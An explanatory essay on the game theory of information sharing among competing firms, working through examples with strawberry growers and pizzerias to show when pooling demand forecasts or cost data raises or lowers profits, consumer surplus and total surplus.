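# Information sharing among competing firms: when it helps, when it harms, and what this means for AI labs

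## The question and the basic model

Competing firms share information when they tell each other what they know about demand, costs or risks before each decides independently how to compete. Trade associations often collect and circulate the data. Kirby (1988) reports that in a survey of 64 associations, 24 ran an information-exchange programme, and eight of those gave the pooled figures only to participants. The subject interests competition authorities because, as Currarini and Feri explain in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, the theory can suggest whether an exchange of data is evidence of collusion or something firms would want even if they were competing. Proposals that AI labs pool safety findings, incident reports and test results raise a similar question.

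The theory concerns oligopolies, markets with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the others' profits. Much of it is about duopolies, which have only two. For example, two ice-cream sellers on the same beach must each order tomorrow's stock tonight. Neither knows how many bathers will come, but each has a forecast from a different source. Would the sellers benefit from sharing their forecasts, and would their customers benefit too?

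### A game in two stages

Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, sets out a standard version of the problem. In the first stage, each firm commits to releasing all, part or none of the information it will receive. Each firm then gets a signal, which is a noisy private observation of the unknown quantity, and an outside agency publishes whatever the firms promised to release. In the second stage, each firm uses its own signal and the published information to choose how much to produce. Economists solve the game backwards. They work out how much the firms would produce under every possible sharing arrangement, calculate the average profit from each, and then find which arrangement the firms would choose at the start.

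Firms commit to sharing or not sharing before they see any forecast, so the commitment reveals nothing about what the forecast says. If a seller could decide after seeing the forecast, even silence would reveal something about it. The basic model also assumes that firms report truthfully and do not collude. They exchange facts about the market but make no promises to each other about stock or prices. They also do not share know-how, meaning techniques that would change what a rival can do.

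In Li's version, a firm sees the published signals whether or not it has released its own. Currarini and Feri contrast this with a quid pro quo contract, or reciprocal sharing, in which a firm that withholds its information loses access to everyone else's.

### Quantities, prices and the rival's response

Firms can compete in the second stage in two ways. In Cournot competition, they choose quantities and the market sets the price, as when fishing boats bring in their catch and sell it at auction. In Bertrand competition, they choose prices and customers decide how much to buy from each, as when two pizzerias print their menus in advance. The products may be substitutes, like butter and margarine, where buying one reduces the need for the other, or complements, like printers and ink.

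How a firm responds to a change by its rival depends on both of these things. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) uses a simple linear market to show how. Suppose a firm's margin, meaning its price minus its unit cost, equals 100 minus its own output minus d times its rival's output. Here d measures how closely the products compete, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if buyers see no difference between them. If d = 0.5, a firm that sets quantity maximises its profit by producing 50 minus a quarter of its rival's output. Two such firms settle at 40 units each, with a margin of 40 per unit. If the rival expanded to 60 units, the firm would do best to cut back to 35.

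If the same two firms face the same customers but set prices, each firm's best margin is 25 plus a quarter of its rival's margin, and both settle at a margin of about 33. If one firm raised its price by 20, the other would raise its own by 5.

*Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced the terms for this difference. Actions are strategic substitutes if a firm does less when its rival does more, as when a farmer plants fewer strawberries after hearing that a neighbour has planted more. They are strategic complements if a firm does more when its rival does more, as when a petrol station raises its price after the station across the road does. These terms describe how firms respond to each other, not whether their products are substitutes or complements. If the products are complements, d is negative and both responses reverse. For example, when a printer maker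 raises its price, the firm that makes ink for those printers does best to lower the price of ink, so the two prices are strategic substitutes.

The unknown quantity also comes in two kinds. A common value is the same for every firm, like the size of the crowd that tomorrow's weather brings past both ice-cream sellers. A private value differs from firm to firm, like the repair bill for each seller's own freezer. Demand is the usual example of a common value and cost of a private one, but some costs are common too, since a rise in the price of sugar affects both sellers alike.

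### Profit, consumer surplus and total surplus

Suppose a bather would pay up to $5 for an ice cream that sells for $3 and costs the seller $1. The seller's profit is $2. Consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay, is also $2. Total surplus is the sum of consumer surplus and all firms' profits, here $4. Raising the price to $4 would move $1 from the bather to the seller and leave total surplus unchanged. At $6, the bather would not buy, and the $4 of surplus would be lost. Total surplus leaves out harm to third parties, such as people who have to clean up the wrappers, unless someone adds it.

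Whether sharing helps therefore depends on whether we measure its effect on the firms, on their customers or on both together. Clarke's *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* (1983) studies a market where firms set quantities and demand is uncertain. When two equally well-informed firms in that market pool their information, they lose, but consumer surplus and total surplus rise. Other markets produce different combinations of gains and losses. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026), a background note on antitrust enforcement, says the benefits of sharing depend on the setting. It says the effect on consumers depends on what firms compete on, what they are uncertain about and who knows what.

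All of these are comparisons of averages. A firm that has promised to share will sometimes regret it, when its signal is one it would rather have kept private. The theory is about whether the promise raises the firm's profit on average across all possible signals.

### Why more information can hurt

A person who decides alone never loses, on average, from free information, because they can always ignore it (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*). For example, someone who is paid $6 for correctly naming the colour of a hidden playing card, red or black, wins $3 on average by guessing and $6 by looking at the card first.

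With a second player the argument fails. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a game they credit to Bassan and colleagues. The first player names a colour aloud, then the second player names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the opposite colour, so exactly one of them is right and each expects $3. When both have seen the card, both name the true colour and each gets $2, a dollar less than they expect without seeing it.

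The same payoffs settle what happens when only one player has seen the card and the other knows it.

| Who has seen the card | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Only the first | $2 | $2 |
| Only the second | $1 | $4 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

If only the first player has looked at the card, and the second knows this, the second copies the first player's guess. If the first player had looked in secret, the second would still have named the opposite colour, and the first would have earned $6. The loss therefore comes entirely from the second player knowing that the first has looked. Ignoring the card would not recover the $3 unless the second player could be sure that the first had ignored it.

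The third and fourth rows give a small example of information sharing. If only the second player has seen the card, that player's expected payoff is $4. If the second player shows it to the first beforehand, the first player's knowledge of the card lowers the second player's expected payoff by $2 and raises the first player's by $1, so together they are $1 worse off.

Both effects have counterparts in markets. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, in which seeing the first mover's move hurts the second mover. If an ice-cream seller can see its rival's order before placing its own, and the rival knows this, the rival can place a large order and leave the seller to cut back. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe an investment game in which a player who knows the exact state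 of the economy can earn less than one who has only a crude good-or-bad signal. This is because the better-informed player has to guess what a poorly informed partner will do, while the less-informed player can predict the partner well. In Cournot markets, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) found that the better-informed firm earns more if unit costs do not change with the scale of production, but not necessarily otherwise.

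However, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. Competition between firms is seldom zero-sum, since both firms' profits can rise or fall together.

### What a second signal adds

The gain from pooling depends first on how reliable the signals are. A signal's reliability, written t, is the share of its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) that comes from the unknown quantity rather than from noise. A signal that is pure noise has t = 0, and a perfect signal has t = 1.

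Suppose the beach draws an average of 200 customers a day, with a variance of 400, and each seller's forecast error also has a variance of 400. The forecasts then have a variance of 800, half of it due to real changes in demand, so t = 0.5. A sensible seller moves its estimate only that fraction of the way from 200 towards its forecast. If the first seller's forecast is 240 and the second's is 180, their best estimates are 220 and 190.

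If the two sellers share their forecasts, each can use the average, which is 210. Because the errors are independent, averaging halves the variance of the noise, from 400 to 200, and the average has a reliability of 400/600, or 0.67. Both sellers now expect 200 plus two thirds of 10, or about 207 customers.

The general rule follows in the same way. For a signal of reliability t, the noise variance is (1 − t)/t times the variance of the unknown quantity. Halving it gives a combined reliability of

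1 / (1 + (1 − t)/(2t)) = 2t/(1 + t).

Clarke calls reliability the "filter gain" and gives a formula for two signals of unequal quality, which reduces to this one when the qualities are equal. Reliability is also the share of the variance in demand that a firm's best estimate explains, so when t = 0.5, pooling raises that share from 0.50 to 0.67. The improvement is smaller when the signals are poor (from 0.10 to 0.18) or already good (from 0.90 to 0.95). It disappears if both signals contain the same error, as they would if both sellers had read the same newspaper.

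Pooling makes the sellers' estimates more alike as well as more accurate. Before the exchange, the first seller's best guess at the rival's forecast was 220, the same as its estimate of demand, and it was wrong by 40. Afterwards the sellers have identical estimates, so their orders will rise and fall together. Currarini and Feri trace the effect of sharing on profits to these two changes, better estimates and closer correlation between the firms' actions. Better estimates are useful to a firm, but closer correlation may help or harm it, depending on whether the firm wants to move with its rival or against it.

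The combining rule applies only to a common value. If each seller is uncertain about its own freezer and the two breakdowns are unrelated, the rival's signal doesn't improve a seller's estimate of its own costs. It only helps the seller predict what the rival will do.

### How the theory developed

Ponssard (1976), in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, extended the analysis of information from lone decision-makers to competitors, whose behaviour may change when a firm investigates the market. Ponssard (1979), in *The Strategic Role of Information on the Demand Function in an Oligopolistic Market*, asked whether rivals should pay jointly for a market survey, and found that the survey's value falls sharply as more firms share it. Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982), in *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release*, studied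 two quantity-setting firms that acquire and release information about demand, and concluded that the firms were indifferent to complete sharing. Clarke attributed this result to the model's assumption that each firm expects its rival's data to match its own, which can be correct only if the signals contain no noise. Okada (1982), in *Information Exchange Between Duopolistic Firms*, studied firms that know their own costs but not each other's, and found that they would agree to exchange this information. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, and Li modelled the commitment to share as a formal first stage, while Vives, Shapiro and Gal-Or covered price-setting and uncertain costs between 1984 and 1986. Kirby found an exception to the results for quantity-setting firms and demand information, and the answers seemed to change with every new assumption. A working paper, *A General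 Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993), covered virtually all of these models with one set of equations. Raith (1996), the journal version, derives the scattered results from a few common principles.

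## Uncertain demand: why quantity-setters conceal and price-setters share

Most early papers studied firms that choose how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. Two strawberry growers who supply the same town are in this position. They plant in spring, and in June the price depends on the size of the two crops and how much the town wants strawberries that year. Each grower has a private forecast of demand.

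### Output with and without sharing

Suppose that the price of a crate, in dollars, is

P = a + θ − Q

where Q is the total number of crates, a is the known part of demand and θ (theta) is the uncertain part, which is zero on average. Growing the strawberries costs nothing. Each grower's signal, s, is θ plus independent noise, and has reliability t. The grower's best estimate of θ is therefore t × s. This is also its best guess at the other grower's signal.

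A grower maximises its expected profit by producing half of what demand leaves after the rival's crop:

q = ½ × (a + ts − the rival's expected output)

Without uncertainty, both would produce a/3. With private signals, suppose each produces a/3 plus B times its signal. Each then expects the rival to produce a/3 + Bts. Putting this into the formula gives B = ½ × (t − Bt), or

B = t/(2 + t)

For example, suppose a = 120 and t = 0.5, so that B = 0.2 and each grower normally produces 40 crates. A grower whose signal is +30 estimates that demand is 15 above normal. The grower would add 7.5 crates if the rival's crop were fixed, but the rival has probably had good news too and will add about 3 crates, so the grower adds only 6.

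If the growers share their signals, they have the same estimate of θ, and each produces one third of the sum of a and that estimate. Suppose the second grower's signal is +10. The average signal is then +20 and the pooled reliability is 2/3, so both estimate that demand is 13.3 above normal and produce 44.4 crates each. Without sharing, they would have produced 46 and 42. Sharing makes the two crops equal but changes the total little in this case, from 88 to 88.9 crates.

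### Why profits fall and buyers gain

When a grower chooses its best output, the price it expects per crate (in dollars) equals the number of crates it produces, so its expected profit for a given signal is its output squared. Averaged over all possible signals, this is the square of its average output plus the variance of its output. Average output is a/3 whether or not the growers share, so sharing can change average profit only by changing the variance. The same reasoning applies to consumer surplus, which is half the square of total output. Kirby (1988) points out in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* that a firm gains from an arrangement that makes its own output more variable, and buyers gain from one that makes total output more variable.

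In units of the variance of θ, the part of each grower's profit that depends on information is

- t/(2 + t)² if they conceal their signals
- 2t/(9(1 + t)) if they share them.

The first is larger whenever (2t + 1)(1 − t) is positive, which is true for every reliability between 0 and 1. So two equally well-informed growers lose by pooling unless their signals are worthless or perfect, in which case pooling changes nothing.

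The table gives a worked example with t = 0.5. Clarke's formulas for profits and surplus produce the same figures.

| In units of the variance of θ | Signals concealed | Signals shared |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of a grower's output with demand | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| Variance of a grower's output | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Covariance of the two growers' outputs | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Profit per grower | 0.080 | 0.074 |
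| Consumer surplus | 0.120 | 0.148 |
| Total surplus | 0.280 | 0.296 |

The first three rows come from a breakdown in Sakai (2016), *Information Exchanges among Firms and Their Welfare Implications (Part Ⅱ)*. A grower's profit equals the first row minus the second and third. Growers earn more when their crops are large in years of high demand, and sharing improves this match, which adds 0.022. Each grower's own output also varies slightly less, which adds 0.006. But sharing also makes the two crops rise and fall together. When both growers expect strong demand, both plant heavily, and the extra supply lowers the price. This reduces each grower's profit by 0.034, more than the 0.028 gained from the other two changes.

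Buyers gain from the same co-movement. Consumer surplus rises with the square of total output, so high-output years add more to it than low-output years take away. If total output is always 10 crates, consumer surplus is always 50. If output is 8 in half the years and 12 in the others, consumer surplus is 32 or 72, which averages 52. Sharing also brings more of the crop to market in the years when people value it most. Buyers gain 0.028, the two growers together lose 0.012, and total surplus rises by 0.016.

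These amounts can be small compared with total profit. If a = 120 and θ typically varies by about 20 either way, its variance is 400. Each grower then earns 1,600 from average demand, plus 32 from its forecast if both conceal or 29.6 if both share. Sharing therefore lowers profit by about 0.15%. The loss would matter more in a market where demand is harder to predict.

### Firms with unequal information

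Clarke found no combination of signal reliabilities at which both firms gain from sharing, even when one firm knows more than the other. In the model above, better information raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. A poorly informed firm can gain a lot from pooling, but its well-informed rival loses. Suppose one grower's signal has a reliability of 0.9 and the other's 0.1. Without sharing, they earn 0.213 and 0.008 from their information. With sharing, each earns 0.100.

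The less-informed firm could offer to pay for the other's data, but this works only if sharing raises the two firms' combined profits. In Clarke's model it almost never does, because it can do so only when one firm's signal has a reliability above 0.96 and the other's is above 0.57. If the first grower knows demand exactly and the second has a signal of reliability 0.7, sharing costs the first 0.044 and gains the second 0.047. A payment between those two amounts would leave both better off, but by only 0.003 in total. Clarke concluded that when all the firms in such an industry pool their information without compensation, they are probably also colluding on output.

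### Why each firm conceals

Pooling could be unprofitable for the pair and still tempting for one firm. To find out what each firm would choose alone, suppose that each can publish its signal or keep it secret, and that it sees whatever the other publishes either way. It helps to allow the products to differ as well. Let the price of firm 1's product be

a + θ − q₁ − d × q₂

and likewise for firm 2. As before, d is 1 for identical products and smaller for, say, strawberries and cherries.

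If the rival conceals its signal, a firm earns t/(2 + dt)² from its own signal by concealing it and t/(2 + d)² by publishing it. For substitutes, concealing earns more because the rival's output moves less with a signal it cannot see. In the strawberry example, the grower who privately sees +30 adds 6 crates and expects the rival to add 3. If the grower published the forecast, it would add only 5, and the rival would add 5 on average.

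Now suppose the rival publishes. Both firms know the rival's signal, which is worth t/(2 + d)² to each of them. The two signals pooled have reliability T = 2t/(1 + t), so the firm's own signal adds T − t to what is already public. If the firm keeps its signal secret, it earns (T − t)/4 from this extra information, because it can respond to it as a monopolist would. If it publishes, both firms respond and it earns only (T − t)/(2 + d)², which is (T − t)/9 when the products are identical.

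Concealing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the rival does.

| Profit from information, t = 0.5 | Both conceal | Firm publishes alone | Firm conceals alone | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products (d = 1) | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.074 |
| More distant substitutes (d = 0.5) | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.122 | 0.107 |

Gal-Or found that sharing nothing is the only equilibrium, even when firms can publish part of their information, such as a rounded figure, and however closely their signals are correlated. The calculation for two firms suggests why. When the two forecasts share some of the same errors, the concealing firm's profit when the rival also conceals becomes t/(2 + dr)², where r is the correlation between the signals. Unless the signals are identical, r is less than 1 and concealing still earns more than publishing.

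### A prisoner's dilemma

The second row of the table describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. When d = 0.5, each firm would earn 0.107 if both published their signals and 0.099 if both concealed them. But if one firm publishes, the other can earn 0.122 by keeping its signal secret, so both conceal. Their customers lose too, since sharing would have raised consumer surplus from 0.123 to 0.160.

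Sharing would benefit these firms because their products compete less directly. When both strawberries and cherries are plentiful, the extra cherries depress the price of strawberries only a little, so the cost of moving together is smaller. The benefit of better estimates remains. Both firms gain from pooling if

d < 2/(1 + √(2(1 + t)))

which is a threshold of about 0.73 when t = 0.5. Kirby gives an equivalent condition and traces it to a proposition by Xavier Vives. The threshold is about 0.83 when the signals are very poor and falls to 2/3 when they are almost perfect. Currarini and Feri give 2/3 as the general figure for two firms, and below that level pooling pays at any reliability.

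When each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, the effect is the same as when products are less similar. Kirby explains that mistakes about how much to produce become expensive, so accurate information is worth more. For identical products and t = 0.5, both firms gain from pooling once the cost of producing q units exceeds about 0.37q². Kirby's firms can also avoid the dilemma because each shares only if the other does.

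### Firms that set prices

Price-setting firms with substitute products make the opposite choice. Suppose two pizzerias must print their menus before they know how busy the season will be. Each sells

a + θ − its own price + b × the rival's price

in hundreds of pizzas a week. Costs are again zero. The number b, between 0 and 1, measures how many customers a pizzeria gains when its rival raises its price. A pizzeria's best price is

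½ × (a + ts + b × the rival's expected price)

The rival's expected price now enters with a plus sign, because a pizzeria can profitably charge more when its rival does. Solving as before shows that each pizzeria's price responds to its private signal with slope t/(2 − bt). If they share their signals, each charges (a + the pooled estimate of θ)/(2 − b).

With a = 15 and b = 0.5, the normal price is $10. Suppose t = 0.5 and both pizzerias see signals of +3. Without sharing, each estimates that demand is 1.5 above normal, thinks the other's forecast is probably less optimistic than its own, and charges $10.86. If they share, each learns that the other is equally optimistic, raises its estimate to 2, and charges $11.33.

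Each pizzeria's expected profit is the average of its price squared. Its profit from information is therefore t/(2 − bt)² if both conceal and T/(2 − b)² if both share. When b and t are both 0.5, sharing raises this profit from 0.163 to 0.296. If only one pizzeria publishes, it earns 0.222 and its rival earns 0.264. Each therefore earns more by publishing, whether or not its rival does, so they face no dilemma.

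The profit formulas are the same as those for the growers, with −b in place of d. The incentive to share changes because the rival's response now helps the firm that reveals good news. A pizzeria's rival responds by charging more, which sends customers to the pizzeria, whereas a grower's rival responds by producing more, which lowers the price of the grower's crop.

### What customers pay for the exchange

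The example below compares two pairs of pizzerias, one with moderately similar products (b = 0.5) and one with very similar products (b = 0.9). In both cases, t = 0.5.

| In units of the variance of θ | b = 0.5, concealed | b = 0.5, shared | b = 0.9, concealed | b = 0.9, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | 0.163 | 0.296 | 0.208 | 0.551 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.551 | 1.259 | 9.469 | 8.843 |
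| Total surplus | 1.878 | 1.852 | 9.886 | 9.945 |

Customers lose in both cases. Sharing does not change the average price, but it makes prices rise more in busy seasons and fall more in quiet ones. Most of what customers lose goes to the pizzerias. At b = 0.5, customers lose 0.292 and the two pizzerias together gain 0.266, so customers and pizzerias combined lose 0.026.

To see why total surplus falls in one case and rises in the other, it helps to ask how prices should respond to demand. Since an extra pizza costs nothing to make in this model, nothing is gained by discouraging people from buying one in a busy season. Total surplus would be highest if prices did not respond to demand at all. It would then be 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. Two kinds of waste reduce it:

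- When both prices rise with demand, some people go without a pizza that would have cost nothing to make. This loss is (1 − b)/4 times the variance of the sum of the two prices.
- When the two prices differ because of forecasting errors, some people buy from the cheaper pizzeria although they prefer the other one's pizza. This loss is (1 + b)/4 times the variance of the difference between the prices.

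Sharing removes the loss from mismatched prices, since the prices become identical, but increases the loss from prices following demand. At b = 0.5, each loss is 0.061 without sharing. With sharing, the loss from prices following demand rises to 0.148, more than the two combined. At b = 0.9, a small difference in price diverts many customers, so the loss from mismatched prices is 0.099 and the loss from prices following demand is only 0.016. With sharing, only the loss from prices following demand remains, at 0.055. At this reliability, sharing raises total surplus once b exceeds about 0.7.

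Even when sharing forecasts is better than concealing them, total surplus would be higher if the pizzerias had none. At b = 0.9, it is 10 without forecasts and 9.945 with shared ones. Among the growers, forecasts add 0.280 to total surplus when private and 0.296 when shared. The growers need forecasts to bring more strawberries to market when people want them, while the pizzerias serve whoever comes and use forecasts only to adjust the price. The pizzeria result depends on constant costs. If the ovens were full in busy seasons, a higher price could help direct the available pizzas to the people who wanted them most.

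### The theorems of Vives

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, proved the general results behind these examples. In that model, each firm's dominant strategy is always to share either everything or nothing.

| Products | Firms choose | Do they share? | Is that the better choice for total surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Quantities | No | Never |
| Substitutes | Prices | Yes | Only if the products are close substitutes |
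| Complements | Quantities | Yes | Always |
| Complements | Prices | No | Always |

Firms reverse their choices about sharing when their products are complements, because the rival then responds in the opposite way. If a printer maker and an ink maker choose quantities, each wants the other to produce more. With d = −0.5 and t = 0.5, sharing raises profit per firm from 0.163 to 0.296, the same figures as for the pizzerias. Unlike in the pizzeria case, consumer surplus also rises, from 0.122 to 0.148.

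If the same two firms set prices, each wants the other to charge less, so neither wants to reveal that demand is strong. With b = −0.5, they face the dilemma again: profit per firm would rise from 0.099 to 0.107 if both shared, but each does better by concealing. Here customers are better off when the firms conceal, because sharing would lower consumer surplus from 0.346 to 0.293. Sharing would also lower total surplus from 0.543 to 0.507.

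Vives also proved that information about demand raises total surplus when firms choose quantities and lowers it when they choose prices. Price competition is still more efficient, because it keeps prices closer to cost on average. A firm always benefits from having its own signal, and when the products are substitutes, the signal is worth more to a quantity-setter than to a price-setter in the same market. We can't check this by directly comparing the figures for the growers and the pizzerias, because θ shifts the price in one example and the number of customers in the other. If two growers with d = 0.5 and t = 0.5 chose prices instead of quantities, the value of a concealed signal would fall from 0.099 to 0.054.

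Many of the models behind these results assume that demand and the signals follow normal distributions, which allows negative prices and quantities. Kirby notes that some other distributions give the same results, provided that a firm's best estimate is a linear function of its signal. A more important assumption is that firms know how quickly the price falls as output rises, and are uncertain only about the overall strength of demand. Malueg and Tsutsui (1996), in *Duopoly information exchange*, studied two firms that are instead uncertain about the slope of the demand curve, and found that the firms earn more by sharing when the slope varies enough.

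## Uncertain costs, and the general rule behind the changes of sign

A strawberry grower usually knows its own cost. If the two growers' costs are unrelated, sharing cost information only helps each grower predict the other's crop, and this reverses most of the results for uncertain demand.

### Growers who know their own costs

Suppose both growers know that a crate will sell for 120 − Q dollars. Each grower's cost is either $18 or $42 a crate, with equal probability, depending on whether it can find pickers nearby. The two costs are independent, each with an average of $30 and a variance of 144.

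Let c be the average cost and κ₁ (kappa) the amount by which the first grower's cost differs from it. That grower's best crop is

q₁ = ½ × (a − c − κ₁ − the rival's expected output)

If the growers keep their costs secret, the rival's expected output is always (a − c)/3, so

q₁ = (a − c)/3 − κ₁/2

If they share their costs, each can work out exactly what the other will produce. Solving the two growers' formulas together gives

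q₁ = (a − c)/3 − (2κ₁ − κ₂)/3

| Costs per crate | Crops if concealed | Crops if shared | Total if concealed | Total if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $18 | 36 and 36 | 34 and 34 | 72 | 68 |
| $18 and $42 | 36 and 24 | 42 and 18 | 60 | 60 |
| Both $42 | 24 and 24 | 26 and 26 | 48 | 52 |

When the growers' costs differ, sharing shifts the production of six crates from the high-cost grower to the low-cost one. The low-cost grower no longer has to allow for the chance that its rival's costs are low too, so it plants more, and the high-cost grower plants less in response. Buyers still get 60 crates at $60 each, but the crates cost $144 less to produce.

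When both growers have the same costs, sharing makes the total crop less extreme. Two low-cost growers who know each other's costs grow less than they would without sharing, so the price rises from $48 to $52. Two high-cost growers grow more, so the price falls from $72 to $68.

Averaged over the four equally likely combinations of costs, sharing raises each grower's profit from $936 to $980 and lowers consumer surplus from $1,836 to $1,816. The total crop is the same on average but varies less, and buyers lose more from smaller crops when costs are low than they gain from larger crops when costs are high. The growers together gain $88 and buyers lose $20, so total surplus rises by $68.

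In units of the variance of cost, the part of each grower's profit that depends on information rises from 0.250 to 0.556. The variance of total output falls from 0.500 to 0.222, and consumer surplus, which is half that variance, falls from 0.250 to 0.111. Total surplus rises from 0.750 to 1.222.

These changes have the same signs as those in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (Shapiro, 1986), which studied quantity-setting firms with linear demand. Shapiro found that sharing cost information gives lower-cost firms a larger share of the market and makes total output steadier. Together these effects raise profits and total surplus, but the steadier output lowers consumer surplus. Shapiro also studied which firms would join a trade association that shares cost information. The only stable outcome, meaning one where no group of firms could do better by breaking away, was an association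 of the whole industry.

Sakai (2016), in *Information Exchanges among Firms and Their Welfare Implications (Part III)*, breaks the change in profit into three parts. For the growers, they are:

- Each crop varies more, which lowers profit by 0.306.
- The two crops move in opposite directions, which raises it by 0.444.
- Each crop matches its grower's cost better, which raises it by 0.167.

The total gain is 0.306. The second part explains most of the contrast with demand forecasts. Sharing a forecast led both growers to plant heavily at the same time, whereas sharing costs leads one to plant heavily when the other plants lightly.

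Sakai notes that when firms gain more than buyers lose, a payment from firms to buyers could leave both better off. The growers could pay buyers $20 and still keep $68 of their gain. Without such a payment, the exchange harms buyers even though the growers do not collude.

### Pizzerias who know their own costs

Now suppose that the two pizzerias know demand but not each other's costs. Each sells

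15 − its own price + 0.5 × the rival's price

in hundreds of pizzas a week. A pizza costs $3 or $9 to make, with equal chances, depending on the deal that the pizzeria gets from its suppliers. Again the two costs are independent. A pizzeria's best price is

½ × (15 + its own cost + 0.5 × the rival's expected price)

The average price is $14 whether or not they share. If they conceal their costs, each price moves by half of κ. If they share them, the first pizzeria's price moves by

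(2κ₁ + bκ₂)/(4 − b²)

where b = 0.5, as before.

| Costs per pizza | Prices if concealed | Prices if shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both $3 | $12.50 and $12.50 | $12.00 and $12.00 |
| $3 and $9 | $12.50 and $15.50 | $12.80 and $15.20 |
| Both $9 | $15.50 and $15.50 | $16.00 and $16.00 |

When the costs differ, sharing narrows the gap between the two prices from $3.00 to $2.40. The cheap pizzeria learns that its rival will charge a lot and raises its own price, while the expensive one learns that its rival is cheap and lowers its price. So 45 customers move from the cheap pizzeria to the expensive one, where each pizza costs $6 more to make. Among the growers, sharing instead moved production toward those with lower costs.

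On average, each pizzeria's weekly profit falls from $6,625 to $6,612. Buyers lose $17, and total surplus falls by $43.

| In units of the variance of cost | Concealed | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Total surplus | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Buyers benefit when the prices vary separately, because they can buy more from whichever pizzeria is cheaper, but they lose when the prices move together. Sharing increases both kinds of variation. The increase in separate variation adds 0.052 to consumer surplus, but the increase in shared variation subtracts more, 0.071.

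The pizzerias lose because of how each responds to the other's cost. If a pizzeria announces that its cost is low, its rival cuts its price and takes away customers when they are most profitable. If it announces that its cost is high, the rival raises its price and sends it customers when they are least profitable. In Sakai's breakdown, this effect is a loss of 0.067. The other changes together add 0.052, leaving a net loss of about 0.014.

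Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) give a simpler account, in which price-setting firms hide their costs to stop their prices moving together. But in Sakai's breakdown, the correlation between the two prices raises profit, and the harm comes from the correlation between one firm's cost and the other firm's price.

### What each firm would choose

Suppose, as before, that a firm sees whatever its rival publishes, whether or not it publishes anything itself.

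| Profit from information | Both conceal | Firm publishes alone | Firm conceals alone | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers (d = 1) | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.556 |
| Pizzerias (b = 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.268 | 0.236 |

Whatever the rival does, a grower gains 0.194 by publishing its cost, and a pizzeria loses 0.032. The growers' dominant strategy is therefore to publish, and the pizzerias' is to conceal. Neither pair faces a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's best choice is also best for the pair.

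Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found the same pattern for two firms and pointed out that it reverses the one for common demand.

Li obtained both quantity-setting results in a single model with any number of equally well-informed firms. The only equilibrium is for every firm to reveal everything if the unknown value is specific to each firm, and to reveal nothing if it is common to all of them. The firms compete in the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from what they are uncertain about.

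### Correlated costs and larger industries

So far the two firms' costs have been independent. In practice they may be correlated, for example because both pizzerias buy cheese from the same region. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the costs, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. Sakai finds that the signs for two quantity-setting firms are the same at any correlation short of perfect. For two price-setting firms, profits rise if

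bρ > (4 − 3b²) / (2(2 − b²))

This can happen only when b is above about 0.78, so the products must be close substitutes, and the costs must also be strongly correlated. With b = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, sharing raises profit per firm slightly, from 0.048 to 0.050. It still lowers total surplus and consumer surplus, which falls from 0.171 to 0.097.

The effect of sharing also depends on the number of firms. Li proved that when firms that set quantities are uncertain about common demand, concealing and pooling lead to almost the same total output once the industry has enough information. The same reasoning does not apply to independent costs, because one firm's cost is no guide to another's, however many firms there are. With ten growers instead of two, sharing would raise the profit each grower earns from information from 0.250 to 0.901 and lower consumer surplus from 1.25 to 0.04. These figures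 assume that costs differ little enough for every grower to keep producing.

Buyers lose when quantity-setting firms with identical products share cost information, however many firms there are. If the products differ, Sakai finds that buyers can gain, but only if there are at least ten firms, their products are moderately similar and their costs are positively correlated. With d = 0.5, buyers gain if the cost correlation exceeds 0.79 for ten firms, 0.22 for twenty or 0.06 for fifty.

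An example with twenty firms, d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 shows why. A low-cost firm that cannot see its rivals' costs assumes that many of them are low too, so it expands only a little. If it can see that its cost is lower than theirs, it expands much more. Buyers then get more of the products that are cheap to make, and consumer surplus rises from 1.26 to 1.47.

### The signs together

The table shows the effect of sharing when products are substitutes, demand is linear, unit costs are constant and firms are equally well informed. The demand results come from Clarke, Kirby and Vives, and the cost results from Shapiro, Gal-Or and Sakai. The calculations above and in the previous section agree with these results.

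| Firms choose | They are uncertain about | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Common demand | Falls if d is above 0.83, rises if d is below 0.67; in between, depends on reliability | Rises | Rises |
| Prices | Common demand | Rises | Falls | Falls, unless the products are close substitutes (b above about 0.7 when t = 0.5) |
| Quantities | Private costs | Rises | Falls, but can rise with ten or more firms | Rises |
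| Prices | Private costs | Falls, unless the products are close substitutes and the costs are strongly correlated | Falls | Falls |

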